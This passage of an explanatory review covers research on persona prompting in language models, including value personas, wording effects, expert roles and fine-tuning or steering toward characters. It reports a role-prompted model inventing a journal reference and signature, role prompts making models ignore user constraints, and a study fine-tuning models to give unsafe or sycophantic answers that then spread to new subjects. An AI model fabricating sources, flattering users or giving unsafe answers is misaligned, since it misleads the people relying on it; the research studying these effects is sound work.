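The value sentences also worked better than demographic descriptions and the same ten answers given as raw examples. The improvement over naming only the country was largest for countries that training data represents poorly, such as Ghana. Abels and colleagues also tried 14 versions of the instruction to answer as the persona, including "Answer the survey as yourself" and a request to predict a realistic adult's answer, but the wording had only a modest effect. The best version described the task as a social science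 simulation and told the model to adopt the persona's values as its own.

Even with these personas, the models' answers varied less than people's. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities, but on an ordered scale it also tends to pull the average towards the middle. Abels and colleagues therefore added a correction. If *p* is the model's probability for the option with value *r*, the new probability *q* is:

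$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\, e^{\beta r_k}$$

*T* is the temperature, and β is the value that keeps the average answer unchanged. Suppose a model gives the options 1 to 4 probabilities of 2%, 8%, 85% and 5%, for an average of 2.93. With *T* = 3, flattening alone changes the probabilities to 13%, 21%, 47% and 18%, and the average drops to 2.70. With the correction, they become 8%, 17%, 49% and 26%, and the average stays at 2.93.

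The researchers chose *T* for each question using human answers to the other questions, and the spread of simulated answers then came much closer to the spread of human answers. The method doesn't change the average, so it can't correct a wrong one. It also can't identify which people hold the less common views, and Abels and colleagues don't claim that their personas predict individuals.

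## How wording and irrelevant details change the result

A prompt can present Ruth's attributes as an instruction to be her, as a third-person description, or as answers she has already given to an interviewer. The facts are the same, so a good simulation should give about the same answers whichever form the researcher picks. It should also ignore irrelevant details. For example, telling the model that Ruth's favourite colour is green shouldn't make it worse at arithmetic.

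### One person in nine formats

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on simulated people to see how researchers word their persona prompts. Thirty papers assigned the role directly, as in "You are a Hispanic woman". Fourteen asked about a third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"). Four used an interview, which the model continues as the interviewee. Most prompts indicated the person's group in ordinary words, such as "a Hispanic woman", but some used labelled categories, as in a survey file, and a few gave only a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia".

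Two of these formats would look like this for Ruth:

| Direct | Interview |
|---|---|
| You are a 58-year-old hospital nurse who goes to church every Sunday. | How old are you? I am 58. What is your job? I work as a hospital nurse. How often do you go to church? Every Sunday. |

In the real interview prompts, labels show who is speaking, and the researcher's own question comes last.

Lutz and colleagues tested nine prompt types, which combined three role formats with three ways of conveying the group. They applied each type to 15 groups, formed from five racial or ethnic categories and three genders, on five open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, OLMo-2 7B and 32B, and Gemma 3 27B. Each model wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles, 100 for every combination of prompt and group. It also answered 100 OpinionQA questions as members of the eight groups the survey covers.

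The researchers measured stereotyping in the free texts by counting marked words, which a model uses significantly more often for one group than for White or male personas. "Resilience" was marked for Black personas, and "heritage" for several groups. The researchers considered fewer marked words better because there is little evidence that real people's self-descriptions can be told apart by race or gender alone.

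Names and interviews produced the fewest marked words in all five models and narrowed the differences between groups. Compared with a direct prompt, an interview reduced the standard deviation of the groups' marked-word counts by 2.6 to 10.0 words, depending on the model. Using a surname instead of an explicit description reduced it by 3.2 to 11.4 words. Smaller rewordings, such as "Act as" instead of "You are", made no significant difference.

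The format also affected the language of the reply. When a direct prompt in English called the persona Hispanic in ordinary words, OLMo-2 32B wrote 72% of the self-descriptions in another language. When the prompt used an interview or a surname, it wrote all of them in English. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, since the interview raised its non-English share from 8% to 13%.

The improvement on survey questions was smaller. These are the average distances between OLMo-2 7B's answers and those of the real groups, where 0 would be a perfect match and random answers score 0.25:

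| How the prompt conveys the group | Direct | Third person | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and surname | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary words | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Labelled categories | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The interview helped only when it stated the group explicitly, and surnames didn't help. OLMo-2 7B was the best of the five models. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did worse than random answers, mainly because they were far too confident. Llama 3.3 70B gave a single option a probability above 0.999 in 88% of cases, though it often identified the group's majority answer correctly. Calibration might have fixed much of this, so the result doesn't show that small models understand groups better.

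Surnames may reduce stereotyping because the model fails to link a surname to the intended group. The count of marked words would then fall, just as it would if the model made the link and portrayed the group well. Lutz and colleagues found some misreadings of this kind. They used "Jeanbaptiste" as a surname common among Black Americans, but one model described Mr. Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris.

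The interview format also made models more likely to refuse or to answer as an AI assistant. In Gemma 3, this happened in up to 100% of replies for some combinations of prompt and group. The researchers removed these replies before measuring stereotypes, so the favourable results describe only replies in which the model stayed in character. They had put every persona in the user's message and suspect that a system prompt would have caused fewer failures.

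Other studies suggest that rewording often preserves the direction of a result but changes its size. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) reworded the persona "You are a native speaker" of a given language and compared the effects on interpersonal advice in 12 languages. The main differences kept their direction, but some became weaker or lost statistical significance. Zhou and colleagues also found that a new wording changed the strength of persona effects. Abels and colleagues found that rewording the instruction in their value personas had only a modest effect.

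### Names and favourite colours

Wording is hard to avoid, since every description needs some. A name or a favourite colour is optional, and for many tasks it should have no effect. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, made this one of three requirements for personas on tasks with correct answers:

| Requirement | Example | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise advantage | A maths expert does at least as well at maths as the model with no persona | The expert's accuracy minus the accuracy with no persona |
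| Robustness | A name makes no difference to maths | The same subtraction for the worst of the irrelevant personas |
| Fidelity | A graduate does better than someone with only primary schooling | The rank correlation between the expected order of the personas and their actual order |

If *I* is the set of irrelevant personas and ∅ means no persona, the robustness score is:

$$\text{robustness} = \min_{p \in I}\big[\text{accuracy}(p) - \text{accuracy}(\varnothing)\big]$$

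Suppose a model gets 80% of maths problems right with no persona, 81% when the prompt names it Victor, 79% when it is named Isabelle and 74% when it is named Yumi (invented figures). The score is the lowest result with a name minus the result with no persona, which is −6 percentage points here. It would be 0 if names made no difference.

The study used 12 names and six colours, in sentences such as "Your favorite color is green". It tested nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, mathematics and logic. It used a temperature of zero, so random sampling could not explain differences between personas.

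Irrelevant names or colours in the persona prompt had a significant effect in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and the largest drop in performance was almost 30 percentage points. Larger models were no more robust. Llama 3.1 70B was among the worst, with colours having a significant effect in 59% of tasks. In some tasks, even the worst irrelevant persona did better than no persona.

Some of these effects may be due to chance, because the score is the worst result from a group. If each of 12 independent names had a 2.5% chance of producing a false loss, at least one would do so 26% of the time. However, names and colours also significantly lowered accuracy in a separate regression that averaged over the personas.

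The researchers tried three fixes. The first added an instruction that irrelevant attributes should not influence the quality of the answer. The second had the model answer without a persona and then revise that answer in its role. The third combined the two. In Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, the fixes improved robustness, bringing its score closer to zero, and preserved the advantage of expert personas. In the smaller models, they tended to make both worse.

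The study didn't isolate the reason for this difference. A likely reason is that each repair gives the model another task, either judging which attributes matter or revising a correct answer without making it wrong. A model that becomes less accurate when the prompt mentions a favourite colour may lose more accuracy when the prompt also contains a paragraph of rules about such details.

The repairs also weakened fidelity, even in the largest models. Luz de Araujo and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, meaning that the model stays close to its first answer. Once a correct answer is in the prompt, a model playing someone with little schooling can repeat it instead of making the mistakes that person would make. This is harmless for a user who only wants correct answers, but it would ruin a simulation of how pupils go wrong.

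Irrelevant facts about the user can lower accuracy too. When Wang and colleagues added a user profile to questions on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, accuracy fell by up to 4.3%. The models sometimes turned a factual answer into personal advice.

### Telling a persona effect from prompt noise

If changing Ruth's job changes an answer, the job itself may not be the cause, because almost any edit to a prompt can shift the output a little. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) measured this effect with a control group made up of "a helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it written by GPT-4. They compared these with 162 other personas, such as occupations, nationalities and political figures, and with no persona at all. They tested seven models, including the January 2024 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

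The real personas produced a wider range of results than the paraphrases in every model and on every dataset. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, GPT-3.5's accuracy differed by 38.56 percentage points between its best persona, an asexual person, and its worst, a person with a fascist ideology. The paraphrases mostly stayed close to the result with no persona. GPT-4's results varied much less, with a gap of 4.58 points between its best and worst personas, averaged over datasets.

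The control group of paraphrases was most informative on questionnaires about attitudes such as altruism and traditionalism. Real personas had a significant effect in 44 of 49 combinations of model and attitude, but the paraphrases also had a significant effect in 35 of them. A significance test can therefore detect a difference between prompts that mean the same thing. The evidence for persona effects is that scores were more spread out for the real personas than for the paraphrases.

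The gap between the best and worst of 162 results will usually be larger than the gap among 30, because a larger set is more likely to include extremes. For results that follow a bell curve, it would be about 30% larger by chance alone. A measure of typical spread, such as the standard deviation, avoids this problem. Luz de Araujo and Roth used such a measure for refusals, where near-synonyms also made a large difference. Gemma 7B refused 28.7% of requests as a "black person" and 3.0% as an "african-american person".

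Paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" show how much noise there is around the default character, and the noise around Ruth may be different. A closer control would use several wordings of her own description. The researcher would change the churchgoing line in each one and calculate the persona effect every time. With *K* wordings, effects *d*₁ to *d*ₖ and a standard deviation of *s*, the average effect and its standard error are:

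$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{K}}$$

Suppose that four wordings give effects of 1.6, 0.9, 1.4 and 1.1 log odds. The average is 1.25 and the standard error is 0.16, so churchgoing clearly matters. If the effects were 3.1, −0.8, 2.4 and 0.3, the average would still be 1.25, but with a standard error of 0.91 it could easily be noise. A researcher who tried only the first wording would report an effect of 3.1. (These figures are invented.)

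Adding more simulated people doesn't solve the problem, as Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, explain. They studied simulated shoppers who read a message about a product and said whether they would buy it. In their model, the probability *p* that persona *i* says yes to wording *j* is:

$$\text{logit}(p_{ij}) = \text{logit}(p_i) + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

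The logit is the log odds of a yes, and *p*ᵢ is the persona's usual probability of saying yes. *u*ⱼ is the shift that a wording causes in every persona, and ε is the shift specific to one persona. If "trainers" sounds slightly more attractive than "sneakers" to all the simulated shoppers, asking a thousand of them will only make a difference caused by the word more statistically significant in a standard test.

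Helm and Priebe split 50 paraphrases of one message about sneakers into two halves and compared them. There was no real difference between the halves, so a test at the 5% level should have reported one 5% of the time. In the worst cases, two standard tests reported one more than 80% of the time. In most of the ten models from the Mistral 3 and Qwen 3 families, different personas tended to shift in the same direction.

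Helm and Priebe's test treats wordings, rather than people, as the independent evidence. For each wording, it averages the difference between two messages over all personas. It then flips the signs of these averages at random to see how often chance produces an equally large total. Five wordings allow only 32 combinations of signs, so a test that tries them all can't give a p-value below 2/32, or about 6%, and no result can pass the usual 5% threshold. With six wordings, the minimum is about 3%. For the same number of calls to the model, 20 wordings with five repeats detected real differences better than five wordings with 20 repeats in nearly every model. Helm and Priebe varied the message, but a persona description shared by many simulated people could cause the same error.

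Some researchers now vary the wording on purpose. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) assigned each simulated person one of three instructions, one of three styles of description and a random order of attributes, and kept these fixed for all 100 questions. No single wording could then decide the overall result. But an effect of wording can look like a difference between people. If one style makes the model more agreeable, everyone described in that style will agree more on many questions.

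### The best persona changes with the prompt

Wording can also determine which persona scores highest. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) gave five small open models about 5,000 multiple-choice questions under each of 41 persona conditions, including no persona. They tested all 48 combinations of four persona wordings, four task wordings and three temperatures. The shortest persona wording was just "a lawyer", and the most elaborate was an instruction to adopt the identity and answer in strict accordance with its nature.

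| Model | Average accuracy | Average difference between two settings | Questions not answered correctly in every setting, among those answered correctly at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.1% | 3.7 points | Over 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43.7% | 6.6 points | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 3.0 points | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.8% | 1.0 point | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.7% | 1.6 points | 52.8% |

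Qwen2.5 7B's average accuracy differed by only one point between two settings, but the questions it got right kept changing. The last column exaggerates how much they changed, because a model that answers a question correctly 98% of the time has only a 38% chance of getting it right 48 times in a row, and some of the settings used a high temperature.

The wording of the task caused more instability than the wording of the persona, and temperature caused the least. However, two of the four task wordings asked the model to explain its reasoning, which changes the task itself, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of wording. The bare label was the most stable persona wording. Guerra-Solano and Li also compared a stable setting with an unstable one and found that the best and worst personas differed between the two. A claim that models are worse at maths when they play members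 of a particular group could therefore depend on the prompt the researcher happened to choose.

### Expert roles and correct answers

Many prompting guides recommend an expert role, such as "You are a world-class Python developer". Early tests, mostly from 2023, gave mixed results. According to Luz de Araujo and Roth, some found better performance in specialised fields, while another found that demographic personas lowered scores on reasoning tasks.

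The Wharton School's *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, December 2025) tested six models on 198 PhD-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each answered every question 25 times per prompt.

On the science questions, no expert persona reliably improved any model, even when the persona's field matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert, and there were nine significant losses. All five expert personas helped the sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the engineering expert raised its score by 8.9 points. The researchers regard this as a quirk of one model, since Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain.

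The test used a standard system prompt that calls the model "a very intelligent assistant", even in the baseline, so the results show what an expert role adds to that description. A comparison with no description might look different.

A persona of an expert in the wrong field can do more harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when given such a persona, declined to answer in an average of 10.6 out of 25 trials, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. These refusals hurt accuracy but were quite faithful to the role. By contrast, a persona of a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese significantly lowered the science scores of only GPT-4o and o4-mini. The other models kept much of their knowledge of chemistry, which is good for accuracy but makes for a very poor simulation of a young child.

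*Principled Personas* reported somewhat more favourable results. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, and narrow ones matched to each question, such as an expert in ancient history, produced a significant gain on average. The gains were small, with each further degree of specialisation adding 0.8 percentage points.

An expert persona that suits one field can also be a weaker choice outside it. In Luz de Araujo and Roth's study, the psychologist persona ranked first out of 193 prompts on psychology questions, 20th on the social sciences and 56th on the whole test. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that expert personas lowered accuracy in all four subject areas of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It suggests that models acquire this knowledge in the first stage of training and can use it without instructions,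 so extra text about a role mostly interferes.

### What a role does to the rest of the task

People often assign a role because they want a particular kind of answer, and multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure whether they get it. For *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected real conversations in which a user had given a chatbot a role and a task. They wrote each request both with and without the role. A typical pair differed only in the phrase "as a data scientist".

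Both versions also included the same one to three constraints that a program could check, such as a ban on commas, an exact number of sentences or a fixed closing phrase. A reply passed only if it met all of them. Qwen3.5 397B scored the other qualities from 1 to 5, using the same checklist for both versions. In the table, expert depth means reasoning that goes beyond a generic explanation, and a fall in the last column means more unsupported details.

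| Model | Met all constraints, no role | Met all constraints, with role | Change in expert depth | Change in avoiding unsupported details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 77% | 52% | +0.99 | −0.12 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 80% | 53% | +0.92 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 80% | 53% | +0.98 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 85% | 56% | +0.96 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 58% | +0.39 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 58% | −0.01 | −0.05 |
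| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 60% | +0.53 | −0.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 59% | +0.05 | −0.04 |

Every model followed the constraints less well when given a role, by 17 to 30 percentage points. This is the study's firmest result, since it doesn't depend on a language model's judgement, and adjusting for reply length barely changed it. The drop was largest for constraints on the whole text, such as required or forbidden words, and smaller for titles and section labels.

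In one example, a user asked for a search pattern that would find mentions of a thirteenth-month salary in German text, and banned commas from the reply. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern. Given the role of "an analyst", it added an introduction, an explanation and a usage note, which contained four commas. It mentioned the ban but applied it only to the pattern. Ji and colleagues conclude that the explanatory style expected of the role competes with the user's explicit instructions.

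The experiment had no control for the role phrase itself. Adding "as a helpful assistant", or any other short phrase, might also lower compliance, and testing paraphrases like those of Luz de Araujo and Roth would show by how much. A drop of 17 points or more in all eight models seems too large to be just ordinary prompt noise, but noise could account for part of it.

The gain in expert depth was clear in six models and absent in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. In one example, a request for code to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries produced a generic procedure. With the data scientist's role, the reply addressed the rarity of septic patients in the data and warned that the usual fluids can be dangerous after a brain injury. Its depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2.

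Longer replies accounted for part of this gain. In the Qwen models, the average improvement in depth fell from 0.97 to 0.46 when the researchers kept only pairs of replies with similar lengths. Four judges scored the same 200 pairs. All of them found more depth with a role, but the gain ranged from 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.37 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Three people who scored 100 pairs agreed with the main judge about as well as they agreed with one another.

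The evidence on unsupported details is weaker. Most of the changes were small, GPT-5.4 improved slightly, and the average decline in the Qwen models disappeared after adjusting for reply length. Models apparently invent more in a role mainly because their replies become longer and more specific. The judge didn't look anything up, so a detail without support in the conversation could still be true. Ji and colleagues examined 321 failures by Qwen3.5 397B in its assigned roles and found that about a third involved statistics and a quarter involved named people or institutions.

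In the most extreme case, the prompt asked for a medical case study that referred to photographs. Without a role, the model refused because the photographs didn't exist. As a "Medical Researcher", it wrote a detailed study, and later in the conversation it added a journal reference and the signature of a chief of orthotic engineering, neither of which had any basis in the request. The scores for depth and completeness rose from 1 to 5. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports that roles work best for advice and in fields such as medicine and psychology, where an invented reference can do real damage.

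## Whether training on a speaker's own words works better than a description

The failures described so far could come from the persona prompt or from the model. A description is short, small changes in wording alter its effect, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat every sentence as something to mention. If these are the main causes, a model trained on Ruth's own messages should do better. But if the model has learned too little about how people like Ruth differ, or keeps returning to its default character, replacing the description with her messages won't help much.

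### Three alternatives to a description

| Method | What goes in | What changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example utterances | Some of the speaker's own words, placed in the prompt | Only the input | No training, but the model has to process the extra text every time |
| Fine-tuning | Hundreds or thousands of messages, essays or reconstructed experiences | The model's weights | A training run for each speaker |
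| Steering vector | Replies that show a trait and replies that don't | The activations while the model writes | Little data and no training, but access to the activations |

The amount of text in the prompt varies widely. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) used a chat excerpt of 15 to 38 messages, while Kinzinger and Hartmann cite a study that used interview transcripts of about 6,500 words per person. Prompts can also include instructions for using this text. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) instructs its digital twins to use a person's answers as "behavioral evidence, not as a script to copy".

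Fine-tuning every weight is expensive, so most of these studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves the model's original table of weights *W*₀ as it is and learns a correction, which is the product of two much smaller tables:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If *W*₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 64 columns and *A* has 64 rows, the correction has about 524,000 numbers, or 3% as many.

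### Training on reconstructed experiences

In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) argued early on that plain instructions can't adequately describe a living person, and that a model should be trained on a character's experiences instead. Their nine characters included Beethoven, Socrates and Hermione Granger.

The researchers started with a profile of each character, usually from Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 listed scenes that had probably happened in the character's life, then expanded each one into a script with dialogue and the character's private thoughts. This produced an average of 1,600 scenes and 754,000 words per character. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA 7B for each character, which took about an hour on eight data-centre processors.

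The training data also included up to 100 "protective" scenes per character, in which someone keeps asking about things the character couldn't know. The model playing Beethoven answered a question about sorting a list in Python when trained without these scenes, but replied that it didn't understand when trained with them.

GPT-3.5 then rated the models' interview answers. The trained models scored higher than two prompted models of the same size on personality, memory, stability and avoiding knowledge the character shouldn't have. They were about as good as ChatGPT, but they reflected the characters' values less well. Shao and colleagues suspect the trained models' shorter replies may have affected this score.

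The prompted models received only a paragraph of description, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of having far more text. Much of that text was invented. In one answer from the model trained as Beethoven, his mother worked as a seamstress during his early years in Vienna, but she died in Bonn five years before he settled there. The detail may have come from a generated scene or from the model itself, and a user can't search the weights for it as they could search a prompt.

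### Training on a writer's essays

In *Beyond Profile*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B on 638 essays by the Chinese writer Lu Xun, both in their original wording and in a third-person version ("Lu Xun points out that...") meant to make clear that the views were his. They then trained the model on three tasks that GPT-4o had prepared from the essays: answering multiple-choice questions about his views, answering open questions, and rewriting neutral sentences in his style.

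| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Content of open answers (1 to 5) | Style of open answers (1 to 5) | Style match in rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B before this training | 0.787 | 2.828 | 2.818 | 0.456 |
| GPT-4o | 0.734 | 3.214 | 2.542 | 0.471 |
| Qwen2.5 7B trained on the essays | 0.880 | 3.214 | 2.885 | 0.937 |

The largest gain was in rewriting. The trained model also chose Lu Xun's own explanations more often. When asked why Chinese literature had made little progress, GPT-4o gave the influence of old-school figures as the reason, while the trained model gave the essay's answer, the lack of a real revolution. DeepSeek-V3 rated the trained model level with GPT-4o on the content of open answers, and two human experts rated it somewhat higher (3.76 compared with 3.49).

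This is good evidence that training can go beyond the facts in a profile, but it covers only topics stated in the essays. GPT-4o was told to base the multiple-choice questions directly on an essay and avoid extrapolation, and the trained model had already read the essays. Each essay had three questions of each kind, randomly divided between training and testing, so about 98% of test questions would share an essay with at least one training question.

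A harder test would leave some essays out of training and ask about the opinions in them. It would also help to put the relevant essay in GPT-4o's prompt, since the study compared a model recently trained on the texts with models that could draw only on their earlier training.

### Imitating people their friends know

Shi and colleagues tested models' imitations of 12 living people, whose friends could judge the likeness. In three-minute text chats, 114 participants talked either to someone they knew or to a 2024 model imitating that person. In the table, a "memory" is a system that looks up facts about the person's life in their old messages.

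| Who was writing | Judged to be the real person |
|---|---|
| The real person | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the full message history, with memory | 44.4% |
| The same, without memory | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 4,000 examples, with memory | 35.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 500 examples, with memory | 25.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a chat excerpt, with memory | 25.0% |
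| GPT-4o, prompted with a chat excerpt, with memory | 5.4% |

Claude was by far the more capable model, but the small Llama model matched it after training on 500 examples, which cost less than $5 in computing. The prompted models could be recognized because they were too polished and enthusiastic, an effect of the default character that training seems to have overcome. The trained models sometimes changed the subject abruptly. Shi and colleagues think this is because real messages often refer to events outside the chat.

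Most of this success was probably in style, since the memory system added only about two percentage points, well within the margin of error. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked at style and opinions separately in *Individual Turing Test*. They compared fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on ten years of one volunteer's private messages with retrieving five relevant memories from them for the prompt. Seven of the volunteer's friends ranked the replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written them.

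Fine-tuning helped more in everyday chat, while retrieval helped more on opinions and preferences. Combining them worked best, although the friends still ranked the volunteer's real replies higher. Strangers who had seen only a basic profile sometimes preferred the models' replies to the real ones, so they were poor judges of whether a reply sounded like the volunteer.

One question was whether the volunteer preferred the opportunities of big cities or the slower pace of small ones. The volunteer chose big cities because you meet all kinds of people there. The fine-tuned model's answer was that the question was tough and both had their appeal. Fine-tuning had made its style casual, but it still avoided taking a side, as an assistant might. With memories added, its answer was that small cities were too slow.

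*Who are you?* (2026) points out that neither study compared the models with a human impersonator, such as a friend of the person being imitated. That comparison would show how much of a person's manner and opinions someone who has known them for a long time could reproduce.

### Prompting, training and steering for a trait

In the most direct comparison of all three methods, the target was a Big Five trait instead of a person. Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, gave models example answers for all five traits and told them to adopt one, fine-tuned them on answers that showed the trait, or added a steering vector. A classifier then judged whether the new answers showed the trait. The researchers also tested whether the models became worse at MMLU, the broad knowledge test, and GAIA, a set of practical tasks for AI assistants. These are the average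 changes over the five traits:

| Model and method | Increase in the trait (0 to 1) | MMLU accuracy | GAIA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, examples in the prompt | 0.69 | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuning | 0.74 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 2 2B, steering | 0.39 | −0.26 | −0.07 |
| Llama 3 8B, examples in the prompt | 0.65 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning | 0.75 | −0.01 | +0.02 |

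Fine-tuning's lead comes entirely from agreeableness, which it raised by 0.97 in Gemma and 0.95 in Llama, compared with 0.50 and 0.32 for prompting. On the other four traits, prompting did slightly better in both models. No method changed openness much, probably because the models already scored high on it.

Handa and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gives the strongest personality but makes models less capable. Their averages support the claim about capability only for Gemma on GAIA. On MMLU, fine-tuning lowered scores no more than prompting did in either model. They ran each benchmark only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

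Steering can work much better than it did here. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built each vector from answers to the same questions under opposite instructions, such as to be outgoing or not to be. At double strength, the outgoing vector raised the outgoingness score from 45 to 98 out of 100, and the nervous vector raised the nervousness score from 13 to 97. Self-interest rose only from 8 to 21, which the researchers attribute to safety training. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors together raised both extraversion and agreeableness. On a personality benchmark, the method scored 9.60 and fine-tuning scored 9.61.

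The ranking of the three methods depends on the test and on how researchers build the vectors. *The Steerable Self* (ICML 2026) found that adding a vector to the activations of small Llama models raised trait scores by about 25%, but that two other ways of intervening in the activations were unreliable. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that prompting did best on a personality questionnaire.

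None of these vectors represents a particular person, since everyone as outgoing as Ruth would have the same one. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) tried to make personal vectors from recorded conversations, but the part specific to each speaker accounted for only 0.4% of a vector's squared size. Using a speaker's own vector made their words no easier to predict than using no vector, and using someone else's made them harder to predict.

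The study also found that simulated conversations predicted real outcomes less well when the twins talked more like their owners. Twins without this personalisation scored 0.277. Fine-tuning lowered the score by 0.148, and steering lowered it by 0.273. The fine-tuned twins repeated whole sentences in about 70% of conversations, which the real speakers never did. Imitating a person's style can therefore make a simulation less useful, at least when the training also introduces faults such as this repetition.

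### A full profile with part of a person

Many role-playing models are trained on dialogues paired with a profile of the speaker. The profile usually summarises a character across a whole book, but each dialogue comes from one scene. In *BEYOND DIALOGUE*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024) give the example of Hermione Granger, whose profile lists four speaking styles, though only two appear in the scene. They checked 800 scenes from a Harry Potter dataset and found a mismatch in 83.2%. In their own collection of 3,552 scenes from novels and scripts, only 4.2% fully matched the profile's character traits, style and personality.

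Their solution was to have GPT-4o remove the traits a scene didn't show and add the speaker's current emotion and relationship to the other character. They also created exercises in which the model had to link traits to particular sentences. The table shows how often the models' new dialogues passed a test of five aspects of the profile, with GPT-4o as judge:

| Training | Qwen2 7B | Mistral Nemo |
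|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 39.0% |
| Dialogues with full profiles | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| Dialogues with trimmed profiles | 44.7% | 43.7% |
| Trimmed profiles and exercises | 56.3% | 47.3% |

Each figure has a standard error of almost 3 points, so trimming clearly helped Mistral but may not have helped Qwen. With full profiles, training barely changed the pass rate, although people preferred the models' dialogues much more often after training.

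The study didn't measure overuse or underuse, so we can only infer what a model learns from the mismatch. Suppose every profile of Hermione calls her bookish, but she sounds bookish in only 30% of her scenes. A model that learns to predict her lines should make her sound bookish about 30% of the time. If the scenes contain clues about when she does, the model can learn when to show the trait, which the models in Shin and colleagues' tests failed to do. If there are no useful clues, or the scenes contradict the profile, the model may learn to give the profile less weight and so underuse it.

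Trimming could have the opposite effect. Because every trait left in the profile appears in the dialogue, the model may learn to show everything it reads, and would then overuse a full profile. This might even raise its score on Yu and colleagues' test, which scores character and style by how many of the listed traits the judge can recognise in five turns.

A study of film dialogue supports part of this reasoning. In *When Harry Meets Superman*, Occhipinti, Guerini and Nissim (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B short biographies of two characters and had it write their conversation, either with a prompt alone or after fine-tuning on film dialogues. Rare words from the biographies appeared at a rate of 40.69% with prompting and 5.18% after fine-tuning, compared with 5.84% in real film dialogue. They also mention earlier models that learned from dialogues closely matching the biographies and simply copied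 the biographies.

Another model matched the prompted dialogues to the right biography out of three 75.5% of the time, compared with 59.4% for the fine-tuned dialogues. Phrases copied from the biography make this task easy, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that prompting works better. The fine-tuned model could also have been neglecting the biography, although real film characters don't mention theirs much more often.

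Both versions still received a description, and the training dialogues came from many characters. So the study shows that training can teach a model to use descriptions more naturally, and that including a description in the prompt doesn't inevitably lead to copying. The steering vector that reduces overuse also worked on this model, without any training. Neither result shows that a model needs separate training for every speaker.

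### What spreads from one subject to another

A model trained on Ruth's messages would still have to answer questions about subjects she never wrote about. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and OLMo-3, to give unsafe or sycophantic answers. They studied how these behaviours spread beyond the subjects used in training.

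The unsafe models learned from questions about medicine or extreme sports, and the researchers then asked them about subjects such as cooking, cybersecurity and home repairs. The sycophantic ones learned from legal or medical questions and faced questions about finance, security and sports. Both behaviours spread. The rate on the training subject predicted the rate on a new one through this formula:

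$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose α is −1 and β is 0.6 (invented figures). A model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would then give them to 16% of questions about home repairs. If its medical rate were 84%, the predicted rate for home repairs would be 34%, and if it were 98%, the predicted rate would be 59%.

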